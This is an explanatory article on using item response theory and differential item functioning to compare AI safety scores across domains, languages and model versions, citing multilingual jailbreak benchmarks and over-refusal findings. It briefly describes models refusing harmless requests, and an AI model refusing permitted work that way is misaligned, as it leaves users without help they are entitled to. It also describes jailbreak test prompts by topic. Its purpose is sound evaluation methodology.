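# Testing whether a model's safety holds across domains and versions

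## What makes two safety scores comparable

In a safety evaluation, a language model responds to a set of prompts or tasks, and each response is marked safe or unsafe. The model's safety score is the share of responses marked safe. People use these scores to compare a model's safety across domains, or to compare an old version of a model with its replacement. Such comparisons assume that the evaluation works the same way in both domains or for both versions. Specialists in educational testing have studied this assumption for decades, under the names measurement invariance and differential item functioning, because they face the same problem whenever two groups of pupils get different marks on one exam.

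In an invented example, a grader (the person, program or model that marks the responses) marks a model's code safe on 97% of the Python tasks in an evaluation and on 90% of the C tasks. These percentages fit three explanations equally well. The model may be less safe when it writes C, the C tasks may be harder to do safely, or the grader may treat the two languages differently. For example, a grader that wrongly rejected about 7% of safe C programs would turn a true 97% into 90%.

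To go further, we have to look beyond the percentages to the individual prompts or tasks, which testing specialists call items. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) starts from the observation that every AI evaluation produces a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a result in each cell. For safety, each result is a 1 or a 0. Evaluators have to decide what counts as one system. In tests of agents, Truong and Koyejo treat the model and its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors) as one test-taker, because the scaffold contributes to the result. A safety score is the average of one row, so it doesn't show which items the model failed.

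### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain each cell of the table by a property of its row and one or more properties of its column. The two-parameter model, written for safety, is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each row has a safety level θ, which is the model's underlying tendency to respond safely. The analyst can't observe θ directly and infers it from the responses. Each column has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. A model whose θ equals b responds safely half the time, so a high b marks an item that only the safest models usually handle well. Discrimination is how sharply an item separates safer models from less safe ones. With b = 0 and a = 2, a model at θ = −1 responds safely 12% of the time and a model at θ = 1 responds safely 88% of the time.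 With a = 0.5, the same two models respond safely 38% and 62% of the time.

Very easy items barely separate models, whatever their discrimination parameter. On an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = −4, a model at θ = 0 responds safely 98% of the time and a model at θ = 1 responds safely 99% of the time. An evaluation can contain thousands of such items and still distinguish poorly between the two models.

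The formula also lets us state the problem with the Python and C scores exactly. Suppose that every task has a = 1 and that the Python tasks have b = 0. A score of 97% on the Python tasks then implies θ = 3.48. A score of 90% on the C tasks implies θ − b = 2.20, which could mean either that θ is 1.28 lower or that b is 1.28 higher. Because the formula depends only on the difference between level and difficulty, a less safe model and a harder set of tasks would produce the same score.

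θ also has no natural zero or unit. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the test-takers in the table a mean θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model's θ depends on which other test-takers are in the table.

*Models*, a Stanford University textbook chapter that treats AI models as test-takers, explains that a simple count of safe responses keeps all the information about θ only if all items discriminate equally, a special case known as the Rasch model. If discriminations differ, the count should be weighted. The chapter also describes how to use this idea to find faulty items. An item that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones is probably faulty. When researchers ranked the questions of nine capability benchmarks by signs like this, experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious were invalid.

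All this assumes that one number per model is enough. Suppose one model reliably refuses to write malware but gives dangerous medical advice, and another does the opposite. Which model has the higher θ depends on how many items of each type the evaluation contains, and no choice of a and b can fix that.

### Measurement invariance and its grades

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition of measurement invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993. Write X for the responses, θ for the underlying level and g for the group. Invariance holds if, for every level and every group,

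F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where F is the distribution of the responses. Once one knows the level, in other words, knowing the group does not improve the prediction. Sühr and colleagues call the condition necessary for any valid comparison between populations. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups.

The full condition is hard to meet, and psychometricians distinguish weaker versions of it. They usually write a response as a linear function of the level θ plus noise, X = α + λθ + ε, where α is the intercept, λ is the loading (how strongly the item reflects the level) and ε is the noise. In the two-parameter model, the expression inside σ is also linear in θ, since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, so the loading is a and the intercept is −ab.

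Configural invariance requires only that the groups share the same structure, meaning that the same items reflect the same underlying tendency in each group. This is enough to say that a safety level exists in both Python and C, but not to compare any numbers between them.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a one-unit step in θ means the same in both languages and one can compare changes. If a round of safety training raised the level by 0.5 on Python tasks and by 0.2 on C tasks, it helped more in Python, but this doesn't show which language was safer to begin with. Comparing the levels themselves requires equal intercepts as well, which psychometricians call strong or scalar invariance. Meredith's own condition also covers the noise, but when responses are only safe or unsafe, the probability of a safe response already determines the noise, so equal a and equal b suffice.

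The usual comparison of 97% with 90% therefore rests on an unstated assumption of strong invariance. Sühr and colleagues argue against taking this for granted even when comparing two language models. Their example is MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal texts raises a model's average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence has risen. A safety score has the same weakness if it averages over many prompts about one harm and few about another.

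A benchmark can still rank models even if it doesn't measure anything. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image-recognition test sets found that the ranking of models held while their accuracies shifted. Rankings are less useful for comparing safety in two domains, because we usually need to know how far apart the levels are and whether the lower one is acceptable.

### Differential item functioning and impact

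Invariance can fail on one item and hold on the rest. This failure is called differential item functioning (DIF), and it occurs when test-takers from different groups respond differently to an item even though they are matched on overall level. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how the idea works at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. Two groups may perform differently on a question because they differ in the skill or because the question creates the difference, and matching people on skill first helps distinguish between these explanations.

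A real difference in the underlying level is called impact. Dorans and Holland (1992) open *DIF Detection and Description* by distinguishing DIF from impact, and explain that matching is needed to compare the comparable. Halpin notes in *Differential Item Functioning* that the two can occur together. A model family can be less safe overall and also face one item that is unusually hard for it.

Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* illustrates two kinds of DIF with curves from the two-parameter model. In uniform DIF, one group has the advantage at every level. If both groups have discrimination a = 1.2, but difficulty b is 0 for one and 0.8 for the other, their chances of a correct (here, safe) response are 50% and 28% at θ = 0, and 92% and 81% at θ = 2. In non-uniform DIF, the discrimination differs and the curves cross. If b = 0 for both groups, but a is 1.5 for one and 0.6 for the other,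 their chances are 18% and 35% at θ = −1, and 82% and 65% at θ = 1. An analyst who averages over all levels may then find no difference.

An item can show DIF without being unfair. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. Matching people on total score matches them mostly on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. In an evaluation made up mainly of malware prompts, the few medical prompts could show DIF for the same reason.

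Whether an item is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. Women who sit a licensing exam for nurses may find a question on breast cancer easier than matched men do, and the question is still fair if every nurse should know the answer. It might not be fair on a test of general knowledge. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* distinguishes benign DIF, which reflects a real difference in how the trait shows itself in the two groups, from adverse DIF, which is an artefact, such as a word that the groups understand differently. No statistic separates the two cleanly, so someone has to read the items. If a C task shows DIF because C programmers have to manage memory by hand, the extra difficulty is part of writing C safely, and deleting the task would hide it.

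### The Mantel-Haenszel method by hand

The most common way to look for DIF requires only counts. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised it in 1959 for studies of disease, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test items. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by score, compares the groups within each band, and pools the comparisons into one number.

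Here are two invented items. Twenty models from family A and twenty from family B answered the first, a request for a phishing email. A different forty models answered the second, a request for a forged prescription, in a different evaluation. The analyst split each group of forty into a weak and a strong band by overall safety score.

| Item | Band | Family A (safe/unsafe) | Family B (safe/unsafe) | Odds ratio in band |
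|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | weak | 2/2 | 8/8 | 1.00 |
| Phishing | strong | 12/4 | 3/1 | 1.00 |
| Prescription | weak | 6/4 | 3/7 | 3.50 |
| Prescription | strong | 9/1 | 7/3 | 3.86 |

On the phishing item, family A responds safely 14 times in 20 (70%) and family B 11 times in 20 (55%). This gap is impact without DIF, because the item is equally hard for both families when models in the same band are compared. Weak models of both families respond safely half the time, and strong models of both do so three times in four. Family A has the higher raw rate because 16 of its 20 models are in the strong band, compared with 4 of B's 20.

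For the pooled figure, take each band in turn. Multiply A's safe count by B's unsafe count and divide by the number of models in the band; then do the same with A's unsafe count and B's safe count. The common odds ratio is the sum of the first products over the sum of the second. For the phishing item,

(2×8/20 + 12×1/20) / (2×8/20 + 4×3/20) = 1.4/1.4 = 1,

and for the prescription item,

(6×7/20 + 9×3/20) / (4×3/20 + 1×7/20) = 3.45/0.95 = 3.63.

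Among models of similar overall safety, the odds of a safe response to the prescription request are 3.63 times as high in family A as in family B. The testing industry converts this ratio to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which gives −3.03. A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group, which is the group whose treatment is in question. Here that is family B.

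If the families did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six (p ≈ 0.17). In that case, A would give on average 4.5 safe responses in the weak band and 8 in the strong band, or 12.5 in all, compared with the 15 observed. The variance of that total is 2.14, so the test statistic, with the usual half-unit continuity correction, is (2.5 − 0.5)²/2.14 = 1.87.

ETS sorts items into three categories, from A (little or no DIF) to C (the most). Category C begins at a delta of 1.5 in either direction, and the prescription item's delta of −3.03 is twice that size. But in Zieky's account of the rule, an item also belongs in category A if its delta does not differ significantly from zero, which puts the prescription item in A. Briggs teaches a simplified rule that uses size alone, which puts the same item in C. Neither classification is well supported, because forty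 models are too few to establish the effect or rule it out. With twice as many models and the same proportions, p would fall to about 0.03 and the item would leave category A. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the ETS rule for category C often misses DIF even with large samples.

In real data, raw gaps are a poor guide to the result after matching. Briggs runs the method on a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On question 8, the boys were ahead by almost 8 percentage points, but the delta after matching was only −0.51, well inside category A. Question 12 had a raw gap of 3 points in the girls' favour and a delta of 1.03, which put it in the middle category.

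The direction of the ratio is easy to mix up, so it is worth checking against the counts. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) used the method to compare students with chatbots on a chemistry test. On question 6, 92% of the students but only 48% of the chatbot runs answered correctly. The paper's Mantel-Haenszel results list that question as an advantage for the chatbots, while its results from a second method list it as a disadvantage, as the raw rates suggest.

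That second method is logistic regression, and it makes up for a weakness of Mantel-Haenszel. A pooled ratio can come out near 1 when group A leads in one band and group B in the other, so the method has little power against non-uniform DIF. Logistic regression fits, for each item,

log-odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁·level + β₂·group + β₃·(level × group).

A nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. Both methods still need a variable to match on, usually the score on the evaluation itself.

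### Anchor items

If two test-takers are matched on the evaluation's own total score, any items on which one does better must be offset by others on which it does worse. DIF found this way is therefore always relative to the rest of the test, and it tends to balance between the two directions. Zeinfeld and colleagues left the item under study out of the matching score, which loosens this constraint only slightly. Their Mantel-Haenszel analysis flagged 29 of the 40 questions on a university entrance exam, 15 in one direction and 14 in the other, and 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, split 8 and 9.

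The same problem arises in IRT. If an analyst fits the two-parameter model to each group separately and sets the mean level to 0 in each, any real difference between the groups shows up in the item difficulties instead of the levels. To put both groups on one scale, the analyst has to use some items as anchors and assume that they work the same way in every group.

The comparison then depends on which items are the anchors, and choosing them is circular, because identifying fair items requires a fair scale and building that scale requires fair items. Suppose an evaluation has three items, all with a = 1, and that separate fits make them look harder for family B than for family A by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.3. If the first two items are the anchors, family B is 0.5 less safe and the third item is 0.8 too hard for it. If the third item is the anchor, family B is 1.3 less safe and the first two items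 are 0.8 too easy for it. Both accounts predict the same probability for every response. Preferring the smaller gap assumes that most items are fair, which is reasonable but which the data cannot confirm.

According to Zieky, ETS handles this circularity in two passes. Analysts first compute DIF with all questions in the matching score, then remove the questions with high DIF from that score and compute DIF again. More elaborate procedures repeat the cycle until the list of flagged questions stops changing. According to Zwick, this refinement improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can make it worse when the DIF is balanced. She advises refining if nothing is known about the pattern.

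Refinement doesn't help when every item is biased against a group by a similar amount. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem, because no score from inside the test can then distinguish bias from impact. In a safety evaluation, a translation may make every prompt in one language a little clumsy, or one grader may be stricter with all C code. A DIF analysis would then flag no items and treat the whole gap as a real difference in safety. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the evaluation, such as experts regrading a sample of the responses.

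### When the test-takers are models

Psychometricians developed these methods for large numbers of mostly unconnected people, but there are few language models. Among the benchmark tables that Truong and Koyejo list, one for web navigation has 14 systems and one of the larger ones, for programming, has 153. Dividing 14 systems into two groups and two bands leaves three or four in each cell. A comparison of just two versions has only one model in each group.

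Many models are also related to one another. Sühr and colleagues point to a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pre-trained ones. If ten models in family B are retrained copies of one ancestor and all ten comply with the forged-prescription request, the table shows ten failures that may have a single cause. The p-value of 0.17 above was calculated as if the forty models were independent, so the evidence is even weaker if some are related.

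Running each model many times is not a substitute for testing more models. Zeinfeld and colleagues gave their exams to six chatbots, 20 times each, and analysed the 120 answer sets as if they came from 120 test-takers. To guard against false alarms, they ran 50 trial analyses with random samples of students in place of the chatbots. This check could not reveal the error of treating repeated runs as independent, because the students, unlike twenty runs of one chatbot, were independent of one another. The error can be very large. If each of the forty models had answered the prescription request ten times, always in the same way, the table would hold 400 responses and p would drop below one in a million, even though there would still be only forty models.

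Repeating an item can measure a model's probability of responding safely to it. This doesn't work with a pupil, who has already seen the question by the second attempt. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can take the same item a hundred times, and if it responds safely in 90 of them, its probability on that item is 90%, give or take about 3 points. Repetition gives a precise estimate for that model but little information about the rest of its family.

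Truong and Koyejo advise evaluators to screen for DIF whenever the models fall into distinct subgroups by architecture, size or training method. In safety work, the groups are often different versions of the test items rather than different sets of models. For example, an analyst may translate every Python task into C and give both versions to the same forty models. Each model is then matched with itself and forms its own band, so the Mantel-Haenszel common odds ratio is just the number of models that are safe only in Python divided by the number that are safe only in C. If nine models are safe only in Python and three only in C, the ratio is 3. The other 28 models, which had the same result in both languages, drop out of the calculation, and an exact test on the remaining twelve gives p = 0.15.

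In this design, the same models fill both columns, so differences in the models' backgrounds cannot explain a gap between the columns. The gap could still come from either the models or the test. An analyst who gives each model a single θ for both languages assumes there is no impact, meaning no real difference in a model's level between languages, and must attribute every gap to the items. An analyst who gives each model separate levels for Python and C still has to find anchors, tasks that are equally hard in both languages, to connect the two scales.

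This search is easier with models than with pupils. Sühr and colleagues note that an evaluator can change a single feature of a question and observe the effect on the same model. If a C task looks suspicious because its instructions contain an ambiguous sentence, the analyst can rewrite that sentence and rerun all forty models the same afternoon.

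## Refusal of harmful requests in ten human languages

Evaluators usually compare a model's safety across languages by translating one set of harmful requests and counting the unsafe responses in each language. In 2023 and 2024, such comparisons led many researchers to believe that models are least safe in languages with little training data.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a test set that others still use. They took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 0.95% of the prompts in English (3 of 315), an average of 3.60% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and an average of 10.16% (about 32 of 315) in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese,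 each of which makes up less than 0.1% of a large web archive used for training. They attributed the difference to models learning many languages from web text but receiving their safety training mostly in English.

*Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports a similar result from XSafety, another translated test set. All the models tested on it produced more unsafe responses in other languages than in English. The belief that models are less safe outside English is still common, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

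These percentages have the same weakness as the Python and C scores: a gap between Bengali and English may arise because the model is less safe in Bengali or because the prompts differ. In Deng and colleagues' study, Google Translate also turned the responses back into English before GPT-4 graded them, so an error in translating either the prompts or the responses could change the score.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026). They gave the MultiJail prompts to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several settings of temperature and top-p, which control how random the output is, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded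 them.

### A term for each explanation

The analysis extends the two-parameter model to several languages:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Term | Has one value for each | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | configuration | safety level, shared by all languages |
| δ | configuration and language | how much safer this configuration is in this language |
| α | prompt | discrimination |
| β | prompt | difficulty in English |
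| γ | language | extra difficulty of the language, for all prompts and configurations |
| τ | prompt and language | extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |

A large τ indicates uniform DIF: the prompt is harder in one language than that language's general difficulty would predict. A nonzero δ indicates impact, a real difference in one configuration's safety. Each configuration is assumed to have a single θ for all types of harm, and the next section examines this assumption.

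Suppose a prompt has α = 1.5 and β = −1, and a configuration has θ = 0.9 and δ = 0. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe response is σ(1.5 × 1.9) = 0.95. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to σ(1.5 × 1.6) = 0.92. If this prompt also has τ = 1.2 in that language, it falls to σ(1.5 × 0.4) = 0.65. Most of the drop then comes from τ, which is specific to this prompt in that language, and a different translation might remove it. A configuration can also be safer in another language than in English. With γ = 0.3, τ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the probability is 0.96.

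### Anchors, shrinkage and repeated runs

This model needs anchors too, because raising γ for Thai by 0.5 and lowering every Thai τ by 0.5 would not change any predicted probability. Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts as anchors and kept τ for those prompts close to zero in every language.

Finding the anchors was difficult. Repeatedly removing items with DIF, the usual method, left no candidates, because a prompt that worked the same way in English and Korean might not do so in Swahili. When the researchers allowed prompts with nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe responses, the procedure returned anchors, but these covered such a narrow range of difficulty that γ and τ became almost inseparable (an absolute correlation of 0.94). The researchers then settled for prompts that varied comparatively little across languages. They ranked candidates by Lord's χ², which measures how far an item's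 estimated parameters differ between two groups relative to the uncertainty in the estimates.

Anchors do not separate γ from δ. Raising both γ for Thai and every configuration's Thai δ by 0.5 again leaves all predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot show whether the Thai prompts are harder or all the models are less safe in Thai. Only prior assumptions about γ and δ can settle this, which is another instance of Briggs's fundamental problem.

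The 275 other prompts each have a τ in each of nine languages, which makes 2,475 values, and some would look large by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave τ a "horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most values are near zero and a few are large. It pulls weakly supported estimates almost to zero and barely changes strongly supported ones. It also helps to keep a language-wide shift in γ rather than in the τ values. The correlation between γ and each language's average τ was 0.08 with this prior and −0.19 with an ordinary bell-shaped one.

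The ten runs address a different kind of noise, the variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. If a configuration refuses a request 70% of the time, ten runs estimate that probability with a typical error of about 14 percentage points. Pooling the runs over the configurations makes τ fairly stable, and estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. Repetition also showed that responses in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili were less consistent from run to run than those in the other languages, a difference that could not be detected from single runs.

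However, the runs and settings do not add new models. Changing a model's settings moved its θ by only about 0.04 on average, while different models with similar overall unsafe rates were about 0.47 apart. For conclusions about models in general, the effective sample size is closer to 16 than to 61, and the models come from five developers.

### English was sometimes the weakest language

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, both by raw rates and by the IRT model. These include all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model family. Of the other 45 configurations, 6 (13%) were least safe in English. Counting only one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English, and 4 of those 6 were Grok models.

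Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Most of this gap came from the versions that answer without a reasoning step, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not know the cause. They also found a higher unsafe rate in English on XSafety, which used machine translation, so the result does not depend on the wording of one set of translations.

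The old belief therefore fails as a general rule, but it may still hold for many models. Zhang and colleagues tested no small open models, and evidence from such models supports the old belief. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful and on harmless English prompts, a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. Then they measured how much of it appeared when the model read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It was less than 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Rewriting the prompts to fit the local culture made little difference. Because they measured internal states and not refusals, the result suggests a weakness in these languages but doesn't show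 how often the models would give harmful answers.

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts had a τ larger than the general effect of the language, and in Swahili 34% did. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. But Korean had the second-largest gaps on average, behind Javanese and ahead of Swahili and Bengali.

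Zhang and colleagues also report that large gaps cluster in physical harms. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the average was 4.02 for theft, 2.70 for weapons, 2.17 for discrimination and 1.93 for self-harm. Theft ranks first only because of one prompt, a request to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, which accounts for 7 of the 15 largest values, between 5.03 and 8.56. The other 11 theft values average about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. The result for weapons does not depend on this prompt.

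To test how well the IRT model predicts a language it has not seen, the researchers left out each language in turn, fitted the model to the other nine and predicted the missing responses. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. The IRT model scored 0.875 on average, and between 0.77 and 0.91 for individual languages. Predicting from each configuration's average safe rate scored 0.70, and baselines that needed data from the missing language scored 0.5.

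Removing τ, which represents a prompt's peculiarities in a particular language, did not change the score of 0.875, because those peculiarities can't be estimated without data from that language. The score depends mainly on estimates of how safe each configuration is and how hard each prompt is. The comparison did not include a simpler method that combines each prompt's average over the other nine languages with each configuration's average, so it is unclear how much IRT itself adds in an unseen language. When the researchers instead hid a random fifth of all responses, including τ raised the score from 0.89 to 0.94.

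### Translation as a source of DIF

If bad translations caused the gaps, better-translated prompts should have smaller values of τ. They did, but only slightly. The correlation between automatic measures of translation quality and τ was about −0.10, so quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated all 945 translations into their languages. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the total. Deng and colleagues had aimed for more than 97% of the translations they checked to pass. Poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones.

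Among the poor translations with the most extreme τ, Zhang and colleagues identified six severe errors, affecting four prompts. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm a car, and a question about which drugs would be most profitable to sell to children became one about medicines. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. These translations removed much of the harmful meaning, and models answered more readily. The grader marked 57% of the responses to the Bengali car prompt as unsafe.

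Most translations are adequate, so translation quality explains little of the overall variation, but a few bad errors can still produce some of the largest gaps. The 1% may also be too low, because the automatic measures agreed poorly with native speakers, with correlations of 0.09 for Chinese, 0.24 for Thai and 0.29 for Bengali. The researchers had no native speakers' ratings for Javanese or Swahili, where large gaps were most common.

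A faithful translation can still change how an item works. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a request for someone's Social Security number means little in a country without such numbers. Some prompts sounded less threatening or more formal in the other language. The native speakers found no such explanation for the remaining 18.

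Translation can change how test items function. *Measurement Comparability of Reading in the English and French Canadian Populations* (2019) compared the English and French versions of an international reading test for fourth-grade pupils and found differential item functioning (DIF) in a quarter of the items in an average booklet. Bilingual reviewers attributed most of the differences they saw to poor translation. In one passage, the French text translated "spike" as *piquant*, which the reviewers read as "spicy". By contrast, *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function*, a study of a health questionnaire, found consistent DIF in only 4 of 35 items, with a negligible effect on total scores.

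Language models show similar effects on tests of ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated benchmarks to about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, they found DIF relative to English in 48% of the mathematics items they tested and 32% of the general-knowledge items. In Swahili, the general-knowledge figure was 69%. Translated safety prompts add a further difficulty, because the model must recognise harmful intent and one wrong word can hide it.

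### Four objections to the study

The models may have seemed safer in low-resource languages because they failed to understand the requests, since a confused reply does no harm and could count as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having another model look for signs of incomprehension in all 50,400 responses per language. It found them in 4.0% of the Javanese responses and 0.6% of the English ones. After the researchers removed these and the responses that the provider had blocked, the unsafe rate in Javanese rose from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English, so incomprehension doesn't explain Grok's reversal. The audit did not cover the six other configurations that were least safe in English. It also did not check whether Grok understood requests in Javanese but gave answers too vague to be dangerous.

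A high safe rate can also come from refusing harmless requests. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as benign or open to a benign reading. One of these is from a user who wants to prevent criminals from using their credit card, and refusing it counts as safe behaviour.

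The grader, GPT-5.2, is another possible source of error. Two people checked 300 of its gradings, 30 in each language, and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. Agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili and lowest in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese, although with 30 responses per language, a few disagreements change the rate a lot. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, regraded 9,450 responses, and their grades matched GPT-5.2's on about 95% of them.

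Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.10, between disagreement among the graders and the size of τ. The largest gaps look less reliable, because the graders disagreed on 18% of the responses for the 100 prompt–language pairs with the most extreme τ, compared with 10% elsewhere. A developer would want to fix these pairs first, so people should read the responses before anyone concludes that the model is at fault.

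The choice of grader can change a comparison between languages. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a baseline grader found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages and higher ones for their English translations. The researchers' own grader found more refusals in the African languages. They suggest that this may be partly because it could read longer inputs without cutting them off. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the baseline grader. (The next section but one gives a formula for the effect of grader errors on a score.)

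Zhang and colleagues concede that their choice of anchors is a heuristic. They checked it with two methods that don't rely on IRT. In logistic regression, the median DIF test statistic was 20.0 for anchors and 51.8 for other candidates, but the corresponding effect sizes were 0.056 and 0.063, so the anchors were hardly better by that measure. The Mantel-Haenszel method worked badly on these data. About a third of its comparisons had too few responses in some bands to give a result, and almost every prompt fell into category C under the ETS rule.

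The researchers also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half of the prompts had DIF, equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the DIF made prompts harder outside English, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. With a more realistic mixture of directions, 27% were faulty. But the researchers took that mixture from their own estimates of τ, which depend on the anchors, so the simulation cannot confirm that the anchors are sound.

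Another weakness is that the model gives each prompt one discrimination for all ten languages, which assumes what the previous section called metric invariance. The logistic-regression check found non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of nine languages for the anchors and 5.6 for the other candidates. With this many responses, even small departures from invariance can be statistically significant, but Dhar and colleagues also found that discrimination was the least stable property of translated items. On the mathematics benchmark, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on an index where 1 means identical rankings.

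The last objection is that the results may depend on using English as the reference language. Because τ measures a departure from the reference, a faulty Bengali translation gets a large τ when English is the reference, but produces a negative τ in the other languages when Bengali is. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the nine other languages as the reference. Between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English, and the rankings of configurations by θ correlated at 0.88 on average. The lists of the 100 largest gaps changed more, with a mean Jaccard index (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) of 0.38, which means two lists share about 55 entries. This is far more than chance would produce, but a team that used one list to choose prompts for retranslation would miss nearly half of those on another.

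### The joint test by AI safety institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test, led by Singapore, by members of the international network of government AI safety institutes. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, four of which are also in MultiJail. The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) had already described the exercise, so the models are older than most of those Zhang and colleagues used.

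On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable (safe and relevant), compared with 73.7% of the other's. Other languages tended to score slightly below English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Chinese and Japanese also lagged, although they have plenty of training data. On privacy, however, English was about 8% behind the best other language for one model and about 14% behind for the other. Some of this difference may be luck, because the test used 148 privacy prompts, was run once, and compared English with the best of several languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, which suggests that a language's effect depends heavily on the model, as the term δ allows.

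In the joint test, human annotators made the final judgment on every response. They disagreed with the automatic grader on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages, so using the automatic grader alone could have created a false gap or hidden a real one. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted.

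Vij and colleagues' annotators found individual cases of the same problem, although the study did not fit a model that separates a prompt's difficulty from a language's. One prompt, meant to test misuse, was about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged responses by the law in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so a model no longer had a reason to refuse.

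## One refusal benchmark, models from different developers

Zhang and colleagues gave each configuration a single safety level for all types of harm. If models have several partly separate tendencies, matching them on one overall level can flag items that have nothing wrong with them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested for this problem on models from different developers. They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University that combines five datasets into one score. Of the 87 models listed, they kept the 81 with complete data, the newest of which date from November 2025.

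Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether the leaderboard measures a single trait that they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests that are dangerous or violate policy.

### Three saturated datasets

Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure harmful refusal. Three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts in XSTest) are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. At a pass rate of 93%, only about six of the 81 models fail a typical item, which is too few to estimate how well the item separates models or to compare two developers on it.

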